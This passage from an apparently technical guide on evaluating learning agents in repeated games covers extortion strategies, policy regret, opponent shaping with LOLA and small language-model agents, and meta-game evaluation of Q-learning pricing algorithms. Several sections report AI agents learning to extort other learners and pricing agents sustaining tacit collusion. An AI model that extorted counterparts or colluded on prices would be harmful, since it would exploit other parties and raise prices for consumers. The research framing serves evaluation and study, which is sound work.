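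People often reject extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, cite experiments in which players refused to give in because they cared about fairness, and the extortioners lost more than the players did. Chen and Fu also identify policies against which an extortioner that maximizes its own payoff ends up offering an equal split. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which extortion did better than a generous policy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortionate players averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. The payoff against a best responder therefore predicts results better for opponents that care only about their own payoff than for people who also care about fairness.

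When two extortioners play each other, both earn the payoff of mutual defection. Suppose one has a factor of 3 and the other a factor of 2. The first policy enforces u₁ − 1 = 3(u₂ − 1), and the second enforces u₂ − 1 = 2(u₁ − 1). Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ − 1 = 6(u₁ − 1), so u₁ = 1 and therefore u₂ = 1. An extortioner also earns 1 against a copy of itself, the same as always-defect earns in self-play.

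This helps explain the results in Knight and colleagues' tournament. The policies with factors of 2, 3 and 4 outscored their opponents in 85% to 87% of matches, but they averaged about 1.8 per round and finished between 200th and 202nd. About two-thirds of their rounds ended in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent, but it averaged 2.64 per round and finished 69th.

Pairing a policy with a partner that always cooperates distinguishes an extortioner from a permanent defector. The partner earns 1.91 against the factor-3 extortioner, compared with 1 for defecting, and 0 against the permanent defector.

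Meulemans and colleagues found this pattern in agents trained with LOLA. Agents that looked 20 learning steps ahead earned little against each other, which could easily be mistaken for unconditional defection. The researchers then froze one of the policies and trained a new, simpler learner against it. The learner cooperated on unfair terms, so the low scores had come from two extortionate policies playing each other.

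## Measure policies that keep learning

The simple learner gave in to an extortionate LOLA agent by changing its own policy over many games. A test that freezes the learner's policy can't detect this, because it measures only what an opponent can earn against the current policy. If the policy updates during play, an opponent can also gain by influencing those updates.

### Why a best response to today's policy misleads

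Suppose a learner in the standing game starts with always-defect. After every 100 rounds, it switches to the policy that does best in the long run against the one its opponent has just used. For simplicity, assume it can read that policy. If an evaluator freezes the learner at the start, the best responder to it also defects, both average a payoff of 1, and the measured result is competitive settling.

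The table shows what four opponents earn per round when the learner can update. It leaves out the first 100 rounds and any single odd round after a switch.

| Opponent | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, then always-defect for 100, and so on | 3 | 0.5 |

The last opponent uses tit-for-tat to make the learner cooperate, then defects for 100 rounds before the learner reacts. The frozen test misses this opponent's gain and overestimates the learner's safety. The test can also underestimate safety. If the learner had started with always-cooperate, the test would have predicted permanent exploitation by a defector, but the learner would have ended the exploitation after 100 rounds.

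You can't tell from a policy alone how an agent will learn. A Q-learner's policy depends only on which action has the highest value estimate in each state, so Luo and colleagues could rescale the estimates without changing the policy. When the estimates are optimistic, ordinary payoffs fall short of them, and the agent soon tries other prices. Agents with the most pessimistic estimates updated so rarely that the researchers added random exploration to make them change at all.

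In principle, an evaluator can treat a learner and its update rule as one fixed policy with a larger memory and compute a best response to it. But for a Q-learner with 15 prices and 225 states, that memory includes 3,375 estimates, far too many for value iteration. The evaluator can instead rely on proofs about the learning algorithm or train an opponent that plays through many of the learner's updates.

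### Regret when the opponent reacts

Many proofs about learning algorithms concern external regret, which judges a player against its best single action and, as noted earlier, takes the opponent's moves as given:

$$R_T^{\text{ext}}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_1(a,a_2^t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_1(a_1^t,a_2^t)$$

Here a₁ᵗ and a₂ᵗ are the players' actions in round t. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero.

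In the standing game, every cooperative move adds at least 1 to the regret for not always defecting. A no-regret algorithm must therefore defect in almost every round against any opponent. Even against tit-for-tat, it averages 1 per round, although steady cooperation would earn 3.

Policy regret corrects this by asking what the opponent would have done if the player had behaved differently:

$$R_T^{\text{pol}}=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_1\big(a,\hat a_2^t(a)\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_1(a_1^t,a_2^t)$$

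The term â₂ᵗ(a) is the move the opponent would have made in round t if the player had chosen a from the start. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari developed this measure in 2012 for environments that react to a limited number of recent actions. In a later version for games, the player's results are still compared only with those it would have had by repeating a single action.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* allows a stronger comparison. Its Repeated Policy Regret compares the player with alternatives that can react to the history of play and change over time. Written with payoffs instead of the paper's losses, it is

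$$R_T^{\text{RP}}=\max_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in\mathcal C}J_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\sigma_{1:T})-J_T(\pi_{1:T},\sigma_{1:T})$$

J_T is the player's expected total payoff over T rounds, π₁:T is the sequence of policies it used, and σ₁:T is the opponent's sequence. 𝒞 is the set of allowed alternatives.

The three measures give very different verdicts on 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, starting from CC.

| Player | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret | Repeated Policy Regret |
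|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 | 198 |

The remaining 2 in the first row comes from an alternative that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last. This amount stays at 2 however long the game lasts.

Low Repeated Policy Regret permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Two permanent defectors also have zero Repeated Policy Regret, since neither could have done better against the other. In the paper's experiments on Stag Hunt, a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, players that minimized a simplified version of the regret reached the good equilibrium more often. But neither player in Stag Hunt gains by leaving the good equilibrium, so the result is weak evidence of how such players would behave in games with a temptation to defect.

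### Some mistakes can't be undone

No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. In the standing game, for example, always-cooperate and Grim behave identically until the learner first defects. Suppose it does so after n rounds of cooperation in a 100-round game. Against always-cooperate, it has already lost 2n by not defecting earlier. Against Grim, it ends up 2(100 − n) − 4 short of what steady cooperation would have earned. These losses add up to at least 196, so the learner loses at least 98 against one of the two opponents, or about 1 per round. Choosing n at random doesn't help, because the expected losses still add up to at least 196.

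The paper proves a general version of this result. Limiting the opponent's memory to one round doesn't remove the problem, because an opponent can store information in its own actions, as Grim does.

The paper therefore requires the opponent's memory to fade. If two histories end with the same L rounds, the probability of each action after one history must be at least 1 − κᴸ⁺¹ times its probability after the other, where κ is below 1. With two players, the guarantee for the simplified regret needs κ to be at most 1/8. In the standing game, the opponent's probability of cooperating can then vary by at most 1/15 across all histories. Defecting gains at least 1 immediately, and the opponent's reaction reduces later payoffs by less than that. The guarantee therefore covers no opponent that makes cooperation worthwhile in this game.

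Another of the paper's algorithms has a more useful guarantee. Given enough rounds, its Repeated Policy Regret per round falls below any chosen level. This requires opponents to have limited memory, change their policies slowly, and play every action with at least a small fixed probability after every history. Tit-for-tat with occasional random moves meets these conditions.

### What an opponent can earn from a no-regret learner

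Low external regret also makes a learner predictable. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that, under mild assumptions, an opponent of such a learner can earn at least about its Stackelberg value per round. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn by committing to a fixed mixture of actions in the stage game and letting the learner best-respond.

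The proof idea works in Harsanyi's game from the discussion of ties. Player 1 picks x with probability 0.79 in every round. Player 2, the learner, then has an expected payoff of 1.63 from x and 1.58 from y, so each y adds 0.05 to its regret. If its regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it has picked y at most about 20,000 times. Player 1 earns 2.58 when the learner picks x and 0.42 when it picks y, so Player 1 averages at least about 2.54. In the game's Nash equilibrium, Player 1 would average only 1.5.

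The learner averages at least about 1.63, slightly more than the 1.6 it would get in the equilibrium. The theorem guarantees the opponent a profit, but this need not reduce the learner's payoff. An evaluator should therefore also report the learner's payoff before calling the result exploitation.

Deng and colleagues also showed when an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value. If the learner has only two actions, any excess vanishes in the long run. If the learner has more actions and favours those with the best average payoff so far, as many standard algorithms do, the opponent can earn more in some games. It can't do so against a learner with low swap regret, meaning one that couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

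The Stackelberg value in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is 1, because a best-responding learner defects whatever the opponent commits to. A no-regret learner is therefore almost impossible to exploit in this game, but it can't cooperate. A learner that minimizes policy regret can cooperate, but this exposes it to opponents who commit to a strategy for the whole repeated game, such as extortioners.

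### Criteria for a learning algorithm

In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two requirements for a good learning algorithm. An algorithm is rational if it settles on a best response whenever the other players settle on fixed policies. It is convergent if it eventually settles on a fixed policy itself, at least against opponents of a stated kind. If all players are rational and all settle, they must end up in a Nash equilibrium. If their policies also ignore the history of play, the only such equilibrium in the standing game is mutual defection.

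Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham set performance targets instead in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (2004). After a reasonable number of rounds, and with high probability, the algorithm's average payoff should meet three conditions, each within a small margin ε:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen target set, it earns as much as a best response would.
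- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns at least as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- Safety: against any opponent, it earns at least its security level.

How strict these criteria are depends on the target set. Suppose the set contains only stationary opponents, which use the same mixture of actions every round, and compatibility refers to equilibria of the stage game. Then a program that always defects passes all three tests in the standing game. If the target set includes tit-for-tat, the program fails because a best response would earn 3. Adding both Grim and always-cooperate makes targeted optimality impossible, as the calculation above shows. An evaluator should therefore report the target set with the result.

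None of the three conditions discourages an opponent from making unfair demands. An algorithm can satisfy them all and still give in to an extortioner, as long as it earns at least its security level. Anthony DiGiovanni and Ambuj Tewari addressed this in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (2022). They call an algorithm adaptable if it has low regret against each of several classes of opponent, and non-exploitable if its opponents have no incentive to use a strategy-learning algorithm that keeps the algorithm from earning more than a "fair" value.

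LAFF searches among several sub-algorithms, each suited to one class of opponent, and switches to a policy that enforces the fair outcome when it finds evidence that it is being exploited. Against every class, its regret provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds, measured against a benchmark that depends on the class. LAFF also guarantees that an exploitative opponent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

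In the standing game, for example, suppose the fair value is 3 and a learner responds to a factor-3 extortioner by defecting. The extortioner then earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it could have earned by playing fair. Its loss grows by 2 each round, so an owner who wanted to maximize payoff would replace it.

The guarantee assumes that the opponent belongs to one of the classes the designer prepared for. It also takes the fair value as given, so two algorithms built around different ideas of fairness could each misclassify the other as an exploiter, like the Coin Game agents with different welfare functions.

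*Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (2002), by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, applies the idea of equilibrium to learning algorithms. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither player can gain by using a different one. This must hold for every game in a given class, because the players may not know at the start which game they are in. An efficient learning equilibrium also requires that the algorithms reach the desired payoffs quickly and that any deviation quickly becomes unprofitable.

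Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that efficient learning equilibria exist in repeated games where players can observe each other's actions and payoffs, but they may not exist when players observe less. This matters for pricing because a seller in Luo and colleagues' game sees its rival's prices but not the rival's costs. A learning equilibrium also need not be cooperative. For example, two programs that always defect form a learning equilibrium if the class contains only the standing game.

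### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means training an agent, called a shaper, to influence how another agent learns. Evaluators can use a shaper to test how exploitable a learning policy is, just as they use a trained best responder to test a frozen policy. The shaper's payoff is a lower bound on what an opponent could achieve against the learner, provided the learner starts every test from the same point.

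LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, was the first widely known method. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its value against the current θ₂. LOLA instead increases its value against the policy that its opponent will have after one more learning step:

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

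Here α and η are the two agents' learning rates, and the gradient also passes through the opponent's step. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners end up in mutual defection.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point to three weaknesses of LOLA. It assumes that the agent knows its opponent's learning rule, it relies on noisy estimates of derivatives, and it accounts for only the immediate effect on the opponent. Later methods avoid these problems by letting the shaper play many games in a row while its opponent learns between them. The shaper learns from its total reward over the series.

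Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and chose each action by producing a single token. Each series consisted of five games of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner saw only the last round's actions and updated its parameters after every game. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the whole series.

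After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round. For the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
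| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma did better than any extortion policy could against a best responder. The temptation payoff was probably 4, since the shaper's scores reached 3.99 in further tests. With that payoff, an extortioner can earn at most about 3.67, because its partner must still get at least 1 to have a reason to cooperate. The learner playing against the shaper got only 0.10, when it would have earned about ten times as much by defecting.

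The learner had therefore not learned a best response. One likely reason is that it had come to defect so rarely that it had little chance to discover the benefit. The researchers measured the pairs after training, so the 0.10 doesn't show how long the exploitation would last against a learner that kept exploring. An evaluator should let the learner continue updating and record when, if ever, it stops being exploited.

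Some checks support the finding that the shaper influenced the learning. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play was not enough to produce the effect. The shaper also succeeded against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, averaging at least 3.95 in each case. But the main results come from five training runs per game with one small model, in games with only two actions.

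The last two rows show that shaping can also help the learner. In Stag Hunt, nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium, while the shaper consistently led its partner to the better one. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation depended on the extra reward, so it isn't evidence that a selfish shaper would choose to cooperate.

### Learning without changing the weights

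A neural network can adapt to its partner even if its parameters are frozen. Language models do this through in-context learning, in which they use earlier parts of a conversation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied how such adaptation affects cooperation in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Researchers trained agents that saw the full history of each game. The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a policy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. With both training algorithms the researchers tried, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random policies or revealed the opponent's identity, the agents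 ended up defecting against each other. Each result comes from ten training runs.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by breaking the training into steps. They first trained an agent only against random policies, and it learned to recognise its opponent and move towards a best response within a single game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent, because the frozen agent still adapted to its opponent. When they then trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

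Such a network's behavior can still change after an evaluator freezes its weights. A best responder that sees only the last round can miss a strategy that gradually leads the network into unfair cooperation. As with any policy that has a long memory, the responder needs to see the whole history. It also needs enough rounds to exploit the adaptation.

The final cooperation also doesn't show that the agents are robust. The agents from the mixed training still adapt within a game, and this adaptation made the earlier agent vulnerable to extortion. The extortion test used an agent trained only against random policies, so an evaluator would have to repeat it on the final agents.

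Shaping takes time, so it requires the same partner to stay. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that learning sellers charged higher prices when they kept the same rival than when they were randomly re-paired, although the tests didn't establish that adaptation to that rival was the cause. A shaper's result from hundreds of games with one learner may therefore overstate the danger in a market where rivals change often.

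### How the measurements drift during play

An evaluator can follow a learner by saving copies of its policy during play and measuring each copy as a fixed policy. Luo and colleagues did this for Q-learning policies with different starting points and learning rates. They compared the policies' paired cooperativeness (PC) and cooperative robustness (CR) at the start with their values after up to 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

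Robustly colluding policies started with high CR but became less robust when they updated quickly, as large updates moved them away from their original behavior. Policies that colluded with their training partners but were easy to exploit generally improved their CR as they adapted. The less colluding policies and those with random starting values showed no such improvement. A robustness score measured before deployment can therefore become too high or too low if the policy keeps learning.

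PC rose overall, so most pairs became better at earning high payoffs together. However, when less colluding or robustly colluding policies learned quickly, their opponents tended to gain more from it. The average payoffs show the same pattern among robustly colluding policies. Whatever their own learning rate, these policies averaged 0.27 per round against a fast learner of the same category and 0.24 against a slow one. The competitive payoff is 0.22 and the monopoly payoff is 0.34.

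The fall in robustness didn't necessarily reduce a policy's own earnings. Averaged over ten kinds of opponent, robustly colluding policies scored about 40% on the Collusion Index scale with the fastest learning rate and 38% with the slowest. After 3,000 rounds, they scored about 32% and 33%, respectively. The gap was wider for the easily exploited policies, which scored 41% with fast updates and 33% with slow ones after 10,000 rounds. These opponents were other Q-learners, so the averages don't measure what a fast-learning policy would lose to an opponent that best-responded to its weakened later version.

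For policies that never settle, an evaluator should also measure behavior over time. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) measures the fraction of time that learning agents spend in cooperative pairs of strategies, rather than whether they end in one. Two agents that cooperate at the final checkpoint may have done so for most of the game or only briefly, and the checkpoint alone can't show which. The evaluator should report the average payoff over the whole period next to the values from the saved copies, because the average includes the losses along the way.

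## Compare many strategies at once

Of the five standing policies, tit-for-tat scores best against its best responder, but it isn't the best reply to any of the five. The best reply is always-cooperate against tit-for-tat, Grim against Grim, and always-defect against the other three. An owner who wants the highest payoff can't choose a policy from its pairwise values alone, because the best choice depends on what the other owners deploy, and they face the same decision.

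A meta-game models this decision. Each owner chooses a whole strategy to deploy, and the payoff is what that strategy earns in simulated play against the other owner's strategy. *α-Rank* (2019) describes a meta-game as a simplified model of a larger system, covering a few styles of play instead of every possible policy. The meta-game is an ordinary payoff table, so the evaluator can look for its equilibria.

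### From policies to a payoff matrix

Luo and colleagues define a strategy as a starting policy together with a rule for updating it during play. An owner who deploys a Q-learning policy, for example, also chooses its learning rate. Their procedure has six steps:

1. List the families of strategies that an owner could deploy, such as robustly colluding policies with a learning rate of 0.05.
2. Draw one policy at random from each family.
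3. Let every pair of strategies play from random start states for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Enter the average payoffs in a matrix with one row and one column for each family.
5. Find the equilibria of this matrix and score each strategy.
6. Repeat with newly drawn policies and average the results.

If the players' situations differ, as when two sellers have different costs, each player needs its own list of strategies.

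Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, earlier used a similar procedure to compare training algorithms. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds and treated it as an even mixture of the resulting policies. They resampled the seeds a million times to see how much the scores varied. This resampling measures the uncertainty from luck in training but not from the choice of algorithms.

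### Three ways to score a strategy

Suppose two owners in the standing game can each deploy either tit-for-tat or always-defect. The table gives the payoff of the strategy in each row, averaged over start states.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Uniform score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 45 | 20.8 | 32.9 |
| Always defect | 23.15 | 21.25 | 22.2 |

The uniform score is a strategy's average payoff when the opponent is equally likely to use any strategy in the pool. It is easy to compute, but it gives opponents that no sensible owner would deploy the same weight as any others.

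NE-regret instead measures a strategy against opponents who play an equilibrium of the meta-game:

$$\text{NE-regret}(m)=u(\sigma^*,\sigma^*)-u(m,\sigma^*)$$

Here u(x, y) is the average payoff of x against y, and σ* is a symmetric equilibrium, in which both owners choose among the strategies with the same probabilities. A regret of zero means m does as well as σ* against an opponent who plays σ*.

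The example has three symmetric equilibria: both owners deploy tit-for-tat, both deploy always-defect, or both choose tit-for-tat with a probability of about 2.1%, which leaves each owner indifferent between the two strategies. Always-defect has a regret of 21.85 in the first equilibrium and zero in the other two, so a regret score means little unless the evaluator names the equilibrium.

In a best-response graph, an arrow runs from each strategy to the best reply to it. Li and Wellman draw this graph and record how often each arrow appears in the resampled games. In the example, each strategy's arrow leads back to itself. Luo and colleagues use a weighted version, which divides a strategy's payoff against an opponent by the highest payoff that any strategy in the pool earns against that opponent. Always-defect scores only 51% against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat scores 98% against always-defect,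 so using tit-for-tat against a defector loses only 2% of the best available payoff.

### Which equilibrium to use

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed using the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

$$H(\sigma)=-\sum_m \sigma(m)\log\sigma(m)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues' main argument concerns duplicate agents. Suppose agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin. If someone enters a second copy of C, B's average result improves because B now beats two opponents. The maximum-entropy equilibrium still gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits C's third between the copies, so all the agents still score equally against it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can include every available agent without biasing the result.

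They prove this for two-player zero-sum games, where the maximum-entropy equilibrium is also unique. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof of uniqueness. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in these games, and any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, so only one equilibrium has maximum entropy.

Neither property is guaranteed in general-sum games. Li and Wellman acknowledge that the maximum-entropy equilibrium may not be unique in these games, but use it because a more diverse set of opponents favors robust strategies. Luo and colleagues use it for the same reason, to cover as many strategies as possible.

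In the two-strategy example, this rule selects the mixture with 2.1% tit-for-tat, since the other two equilibria have an entropy of zero. Each owner then averages about 21.3, barely more than under permanent defection, although both could get 45. Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat to the pool introduces no new behavior, but it changes which equilibrium the rule selects. Choosing between the two copies at random is an equilibrium with an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.12 for the mixture that is mostly defection, so the rule now selects universal tit-for-tat, and the regret of always-defect rises from 0 to 21.85.

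Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show the same weakness in Chicken, where two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. Duplicating "straight" turns the equilibrium with the highest entropy into the one with the lowest. They propose a measure of entropy that treats identical strategies as one and can also account for similar ones. With it, their method still selects the original equilibrium. Pools of trained policies may rarely contain exact duplicates, but they often contain near-duplicates, especially when they include the same kind of policy at several learning rates. An evaluator who uses ordinary entropy should therefore also report the other equilibria and what the players earn in them.

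### Seventeen negotiators

Li and Wellman compared 14 learning methods and three simple rules in Deal or No Deal, the game of dividing items described earlier. In one version, players had ten rounds to agree, with no penalty for delay. In the other, they had up to 30 rounds, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and later deals were worth less.

The same four methods had the lowest NE-regret in both versions, and three of them searched ahead during play. In the version without delay costs, uniform score ranked the methods differently from NE-regret. For example, an agent that added search to a PPO-trained network came third on uniform score but eighth on NE-regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to success against weak opponents.

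NE-regret measures only what a strategy earns for its owner, so Li and Wellman also multiplied each agent's payoff against an equilibrium opponent by that opponent's payoff. Each player valued the whole set of items at 10 points. The product was about 44 for the best agents, both with and without delay costs. A rule that always demanded the most valuable share and never accepted an offer scored 6.6 without delay costs and 2.3 with them. Without delay costs, this rule had less regret than one that accepted every offer (1.8 against 3.2 points), but with them it had more (4.5 against 1.9). Whether a hard bargainer ranks above a soft one by regret can therefore depend on the rules of the game.

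### Ten pricing strategies over 10,000 rounds

Luo and colleagues used the meta-game to test whether collusion survives when each owner chooses its pricing strategy selfishly. Their Q-learning pool contained ten strategies. Nine paired each of three policy categories (less colluding, colluding and robustly colluding) with each of three learning rates (0.5, 0.05 and 0.005). The tenth was a randomly initialised policy with a learning rate of 0.5. They drew 40 sets of policies and let every pair play from 100 random start states. Each seller could choose from 15 prices.

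With equal unit costs of 1, they report a pure equilibrium in which both owners deploy a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate. The sellers reach a Collusion Index of roughly 70% in this equilibrium and about 50% in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Collusion can therefore be a selfish choice even when the sellers didn't train together.

These percentages are running averages over 100 rounds. Payoffs over the full 10,000 rounds are lower because they include what the strategies lose while adapting. Two fast colluding strategies average 0.28 per round, or about 50% on the index. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for each maximum-entropy equilibrium. These figures come from payoffs published to only two decimals, so they could be off by several points.

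| Setting | Strategies in the equilibrium, with learning rates | Index over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | Colluding 0.5 (49%); robustly colluding 0.05 (28%), 0.005 (13%) and 0.5 (10%) | about 37% |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | Robustly colluding 0.005 (83%); less colluding 0.5 (17%) | about 20% |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | Robustly colluding 0.005 (53%); less colluding 0.005 (23%); colluding 0.5 (17%) and 0.005 (8%) | about 20% |
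| Costs 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | High-cost seller: robustly colluding 0.005 (76%), colluding 0.005 (24%). Low-cost seller: less colluding 0.005 (91%) and 0.5 (9%) | about 28% |

The best learning rate depends on the starting policy. As the earlier measurements of drift suggest, fast learning helps the easily exploited colluding policies but weakens the robust ones. In games of only 3,000 rounds, the colluding policies have too little time to recover from early losses, so they drop out of the equilibrium.

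Pessimistic starting values have a similar effect because they make sellers less likely to adapt towards cooperation. With the most pessimistic values, both owners choose a robustly colluding policy with a rate of 0.5. Luo and colleagues also built a pool with both optimistic and moderately pessimistic versions. The optimistic, fast colluding strategy had the highest uniform score in this pool, but its NE-regret was 0.010 per round, over 8 points on the index scale. Robustly colluding strategies with pessimistic values exploited it, and the equilibrium contained only strategies of this kind.

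Lower costs for both sellers reduced collusion, even though they made it more profitable. Luo and colleagues attribute the reduction to the greater reward for undercutting a rival.

### Why unequal costs weaken collusion

When one seller has a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the low-cost seller mostly chooses a less collusive policy that hardly adapts. The high-cost seller can't profitably punish it and chooses a slow, robust policy to limit its losses. In Luo and colleagues' payoff table, both sellers still average more per round than under competition, by about 0.05 for the low-cost seller and 0.02 for the high-cost seller. Full collusion would add 0.13 for each. The paper concludes that collusion no longer persists, but these payoffs support only a weaker claim.

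Emilio Calvano and colleagues had found a Collusion Index of 75.9% in a game where one seller's cost was twice the other's. They paired algorithms with identical settings and let them learn together for a very long time (about 1.5 million rounds in the case Luo and colleagues cite). In the meta-game, the sellers' policies come from different training runs, play lasts 10,000 rounds, and each owner can choose a strategy that exploits its rival's.

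Judging by the payoffs, this freedom of choice seems to account for much of the difference. In the game with unequal costs, two randomly initialised Q-learners with the same learning rate earn 0.28 and 0.38, an index of about 69%, despite having only 10,000 rounds. But the owner of the low-cost seller can raise its own payoff from 0.38 to 0.41 by switching to a slow, less colluding policy, which cuts the rival's payoff from 0.28 to 0.17. An experiment that gives both sellers the same algorithm doesn't test this option.

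The comparison is not exact because the earlier study had a larger cost gap and gave its algorithms far longer to learn. The meta-game also assumes that each owner knows the other's cost, and an owner who was unsure of it might choose differently.

### The result depends on the pool

An equilibrium of a meta-game rules out profitable switches only to strategies in the pool, so adding even a poor strategy can change the equilibrium. In the standing game, suppose owners can deploy always-cooperate, the most exploitable of the standing policies, as well as tit-for-tat and always-defect. Universal tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium, because an owner who switches to always-cooperate earns 57.8 instead of 45. The maximum-entropy equilibrium changes from 98% always-defect to 26% always-cooperate, 45% tit-for-tat and 30% always-defect, and each owner's average payoff almost doubles, from about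 21.3 to about 41.8.

Luo and colleagues tested their result with a second pool of only colluding and robustly colluding policies, with five learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7. None of the reported equilibria for this pool includes a colluding policy. The maximum-entropy equilibrium has robustly colluding policies with learning rates of 0.5 (60%) and 0.3 (40%), and collusion is around 40%. The colluding policies still have low regret, between 0.0019 and 0.0036 per round, or at most 3 points on the index scale.

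This pool left out the less colluding, random and slow-learning strategies. Removing alternatives can't give an owner a new reason to switch, so either the added learning rates or chance differences between the simulations must have displaced the colluding policies. In the original pool, the fast colluding strategy and all three robustly colluding ones earn 0.28 against a fast colluding rival, so the pure equilibrium depends on differences in the third decimal place. The experiments are fairly good evidence that some collusion survives in this game when owners choose selfishly, but weak evidence of which policy an owner would deploy.

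Changing the algorithm in the pool has a larger effect. Luo and colleagues built a separate meta-game from 13 UCB strategies with an adjustable weight on new observations. The equilibrium is an even mixture of colluding and robustly colluding policies with that weight set to 0.5. These policies average about 0.30 per round, or roughly two-thirds on the index, more than the Q-learning strategies achieve in their own meta-game.

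The researchers added the untrained Q-learner mentioned earlier to this pool. It has zero regret among the UCB strategies and a probability of 48% in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, whereas among the ten Q-learning strategies it had a regret of 0.008 and was not in the equilibrium. Its uniform score is still lower than that of every colluding or robustly colluding UCB strategy, so a ranking by average payoff would have hidden how well it does against the strategies that owners have reason to choose.

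The high level of collusion among UCB strategies therefore describes a market where every owner has to use UCB. Before relying on this result, an evaluator should add strategies from other algorithms and a best response trained against the equilibrium mixture. If a new strategy earns more than the equilibrium payoff, the pool was too small.

### Rankings from best-response dynamics

Owners may never reach a mixed equilibrium. Best-response dynamics instead model them as revising their choices one at a time, each switching to the best reply to what the other currently deploys. The process ends in a sink equilibrium, which is either a pair of strategies that neither owner wants to leave or a group of pairs that the process keeps moving within. An evaluator can rank strategies by their payoffs in the sinks, including those where the choices cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *α-Rank* uses a related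 evolutionary process that allows switches to any reply at least as good as the current choice.

With tit-for-tat and always-defect in the pool, the process has two sinks, one where both owners deploy tit-for-tat and one where both defect. The dynamics move away from the mixed equilibrium that maximum entropy selects, because tit-for-tat is the better reply as soon as the probability of meeting it is above 2.1%, and always-defect is better below that. But the dynamics don't determine which sink the owners reach. If one owner deploys tit-for-tat and the other defects, the outcome depends on who revises their choice first.

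Adding always-cooperate now has the opposite effect. If both owners start with tit-for-tat, one switches to always-cooperate to avoid the cycles of retaliation. The other then switches to always-defect and gets 97.25, leaving the cooperator with 2.25. The cooperator therefore switches to defection too. Mutual defection is the only sink left, and each owner ends up with 21.25. Maximum entropy gives a payoff of 41.8 for the same pool.

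## Measure language-model agents

A pricing strategy can also be a language model that takes a description of the market as input and outputs a price. Luo and colleagues tested such agents with the same measures they used for their Q-learning policies and compared them in a meta-game. However, it takes more work to find out what policy a language model follows.

### The prompt and the history are part of the policy

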